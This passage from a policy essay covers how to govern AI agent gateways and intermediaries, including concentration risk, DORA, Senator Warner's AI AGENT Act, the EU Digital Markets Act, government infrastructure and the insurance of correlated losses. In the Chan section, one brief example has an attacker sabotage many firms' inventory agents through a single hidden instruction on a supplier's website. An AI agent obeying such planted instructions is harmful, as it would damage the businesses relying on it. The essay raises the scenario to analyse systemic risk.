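By contrast, financial regulators mostly see advantages in large suppliers, accept that firms will keep using them, and want to limit the damage when they fail. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, warning that one breakdown at a widely shared supplier can "reverberate across the financial system".

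*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that most AI rules overlook the risk of a supplier failing. The EU's AI Act and similar standards set requirements for safety, fairness and documentation. A bank could use a system that meets all of them and still have no other way to approve loans if the system's supplier fails. Shelby proposes that each firm list its AI suppliers, rank them by how essential and how replaceable they are, set a limit on the disruption it can tolerate, and prepare a fallback.

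The limit has to cover errors as well as hours of downtime. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that keeps answering promptly while its customers change and its judgements get worse. The service is then "continuously available and continuously wrong", which would not count as a failure under a rule that measures only downtime. A gateway's regulator would similarly need to set a limit on false refusals and missed threats.

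The European Central Bank similarly advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

Much depends on which intermediaries the duties cover. A threshold based on the number of users would be easy to apply, but a gateway with a million hobbyists may matter less than one with 200 hospitals. DORA's criteria are better suited because they include what customers use a supplier for and whether they could replace it, but they take longer to assess. Regulators first designated critical suppliers ten months after DORA began to apply, and an intermediary can grow quickly in that time. OpenRouter's traffic grew thirtyfold in the year to November 2026.

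### Keep every hub replaceable

Supporters of interoperability think that regulating a dominant hub is too accepting of its dominance. If customers can leave easily, an operator that abuses them loses business, and an outage does less harm because they can switch to another hub. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) supports interoperability on commercial grounds, arguing that AI start-ups should be able to compete with the largest technology companies on equal terms.

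Senator Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea behind it to earlier American telephone rules. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach other companies' devices to the network, and later rules let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. Both made it easier for new firms to compete.

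The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to consumer platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them, and the platform would have to give that agent access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform that runs its own agent would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection. AI services count as platforms too, so a large enough chatbot company would have to open its service to other companies' agents.

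The agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. They would have to protect the user's data, avoid acting against her interests and keep real-time records of their actions. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe her the same duties. These requirements would affect orchestrators that hire outside agents in the middle of a job.

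Under the draft, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before connecting to a platform, and the FTC could later remove the provider. Even someone who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider, though the FTC could reduce the burden by letting people vouch for themselves. A platform could turn away an agent that is unregistered or repeatedly helps fraud. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to give reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem. The provider could appeal, but the appeal clause sets no deadline for the FTC's decision.

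Warner introduced the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill leaves important cases open. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it assumes agents will use a separate access point to enter a platform, and doesn't cover an agent that operates the user's own browser. Comet, the browser at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, works this way. The bill also doesn't settle who pays if an approved agent misunderstands "book a good hotel in New York" and spends far more than its user expected. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce the reliable records of why agents acted that enforcement would require. She also raises a serious political objection. A 2026 Supreme Court decision lets the president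 dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so the White House could influence which agents the FTC removes from the register and use it to exclude a disfavoured company.

### What the EU's experience suggests

The EU has tried to impose interoperability through its Digital Markets Act, which requires very large platforms, called gatekeepers, to let competitors connect to some of their services. The act's list of covered services, as adopted in 2022, includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models or agent gateways.

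Supporters of the act argue that the duties have to apply in advance because ordinary competition cases take so long that the competitor may be gone before the verdict. Apple, the most vocal critic, has said that opening its devices to other companies exposes users' private data. It went to court to challenge the European Commission's 2025 instructions on interoperability, and it delayed some features in Europe. Every new connection does give attackers another way in, but a platform that judges its competitors' security has a motive to find them unsafe. Goodman cites the difficulty of enforcing these provisions against Apple and Meta as a warning for Warner's bill.

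Cloud services are a better test case for agent gateways than phones are. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 October that the Commission had drafted a decision to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Under that decision and DORA together, the same company would have to be dependable enough for banks to rely on and easy for them to leave. Those aims are compatible in principle, since a bank that can leave has a fallback. But an operator that connects its systems to competitors' has more interfaces to secure and test.

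### What governments should provide themselves

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan asks which parts of this system companies would build anyway. He works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. He expects companies to build tools that let users limit and reverse an agent's actions, because people prefer agents they can control. He also expects them to build protocols for agents to deal with websites and each other, because agents are of little use without them.

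He finds only one clear job for governments. An agent may need to prove its owner's identity with an official document, and only a government can let others verify that document. A new supplier to the bottling plant, for example, might be able to confirm within seconds that the purchasing agent acts for a registered company.

On security, fair treatment and interoperability, Chan recommends that governments monitor the market and step in only if they find evidence of failure. He points out that governments may lack the skill to build such systems themselves, and that users may fear surveillance if they do. He saw no evidence yet that infrastructure providers were favouring some agents over others. Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's assistant is the kind of evidence he had in mind, although Amazon said its reason was security.

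Chan's argument is weakest on risks that affect everyone at once. Customers rarely choose an agent because it makes the whole economy safer, so companies gain little by spending money to reduce these risks. In his example, several businesses use inventory agents from the same company, and an attacker could sabotage all of them with one hidden instruction on a supplier's website. Companies would have to pool their records to spot the attack, and they may not want to help competitors. If regulators wait for evidence of a shared failure, they may act only after one has happened. In finance, the US government standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash, and created a council to watch for such risks only after the 2008 crisis.

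### Losses that strike every client at once

Even without a new law, insurers could put pressure on intermediaries by charging more to firms that depend on fragile ones. But shared intermediaries also make agents hard to insure.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the losses all come from one gateway with a 1% chance per year of failing badly, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the gateway fails. If holding money in reserve costs 8% a year, the insurer would need to charge each firm about $11,000 a year in the first case and $89,000 in the second.

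Insurers therefore limit cover for such events. Many policies pay for a supplier's outage only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more. A wait that long would have ruled out claims for the Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages of June 2025. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% of the $5.4 billion that the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies.

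In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers exclude risks they can't yet bear, such as failures of upstream AI model providers. They report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They also warn that many existing policies neither mention AI agents nor exclude them, so insurers may owe money for risks they never priced. For the largest disasters, they suggest government guarantees, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and a mutual insurer that would cover AI developers and be jointly owned by them. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they know the market but also stand to gain from it.

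The 80% figure leaves open whether most developers already keep a backup provider, since a developer could use one of the three main providers and hold another in reserve. If most do, shared losses should be smaller than these figures suggest, but a second contract helps only if the developer can switch to it when the main provider fails. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 insured firms have a backup, half of those have tested it with their current agents, and half of the tested backups would avoid whatever stopped the main provider. Only 200 firms are then protected, and the insurer still owes $800 million to the other 800.

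The overlapping outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on 3 September show why the last of those fractions matters. An insurer shouldn't give a discount for a backup until it has seen the result of a real switch at a busy time, with the main provider turned off. A survey of only whether developers have a second provider can't provide that result.

### When a licence protects its holder

The three approaches conflict most over how easy it should be to leave an intermediary. Card payments gave investigators a chokepoint because sellers couldn't quickly find another bank. Competition policy tries to make switching quick, but if the plant can move to another gateway in an afternoon, a fraudster banned by the first gateway can do the same.

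Compulsory routing also favours large operators. If audits and security staff for a licence cost $2 million a year, a gateway with a million customers pays $2 per customer, while one with 10,000 pays $200. The smaller operator has to charge more or leave the market, and the remaining operators are then guaranteed business because the law requires customers to use a gateway.

Dependence on a central intermediary is hard to undo, as clearing shows. LCH in London has long handled most interest-rate swaps in euros. When the UK left the EU, the EU wanted to move this business under its supervision, but cutting European banks off from LCH would have endangered the financial stability that clearing was meant to protect. The EU has extended LCH's permission several times, most recently until June 2028. Since 2025 it has also required some firms to keep a working account at a clearing house inside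 the EU, so that they have an alternative if they lose access to LCH.

American telephone regulation suggests a partial solution. After the 1968 ruling, AT&T required customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective device it supplied. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with published technical standards, and customers could directly connect any equipment that met them. A law on agents could likewise require a check on certain payments but let any accredited gateway perform it. Customers could take their rules and records with them when they changed gateways, and the gateways would share a list of banned agents so that a fraudster caught by one couldn't switch to another.

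Accreditation would still leave a difficult choice about who writes the checks. If each gateway wrote its own, fraudsters would look for the most lenient gateway. If the law made all gateways use one official set of rules, a single mistake in an update could stop every gateway in the country, however many companies ran them.
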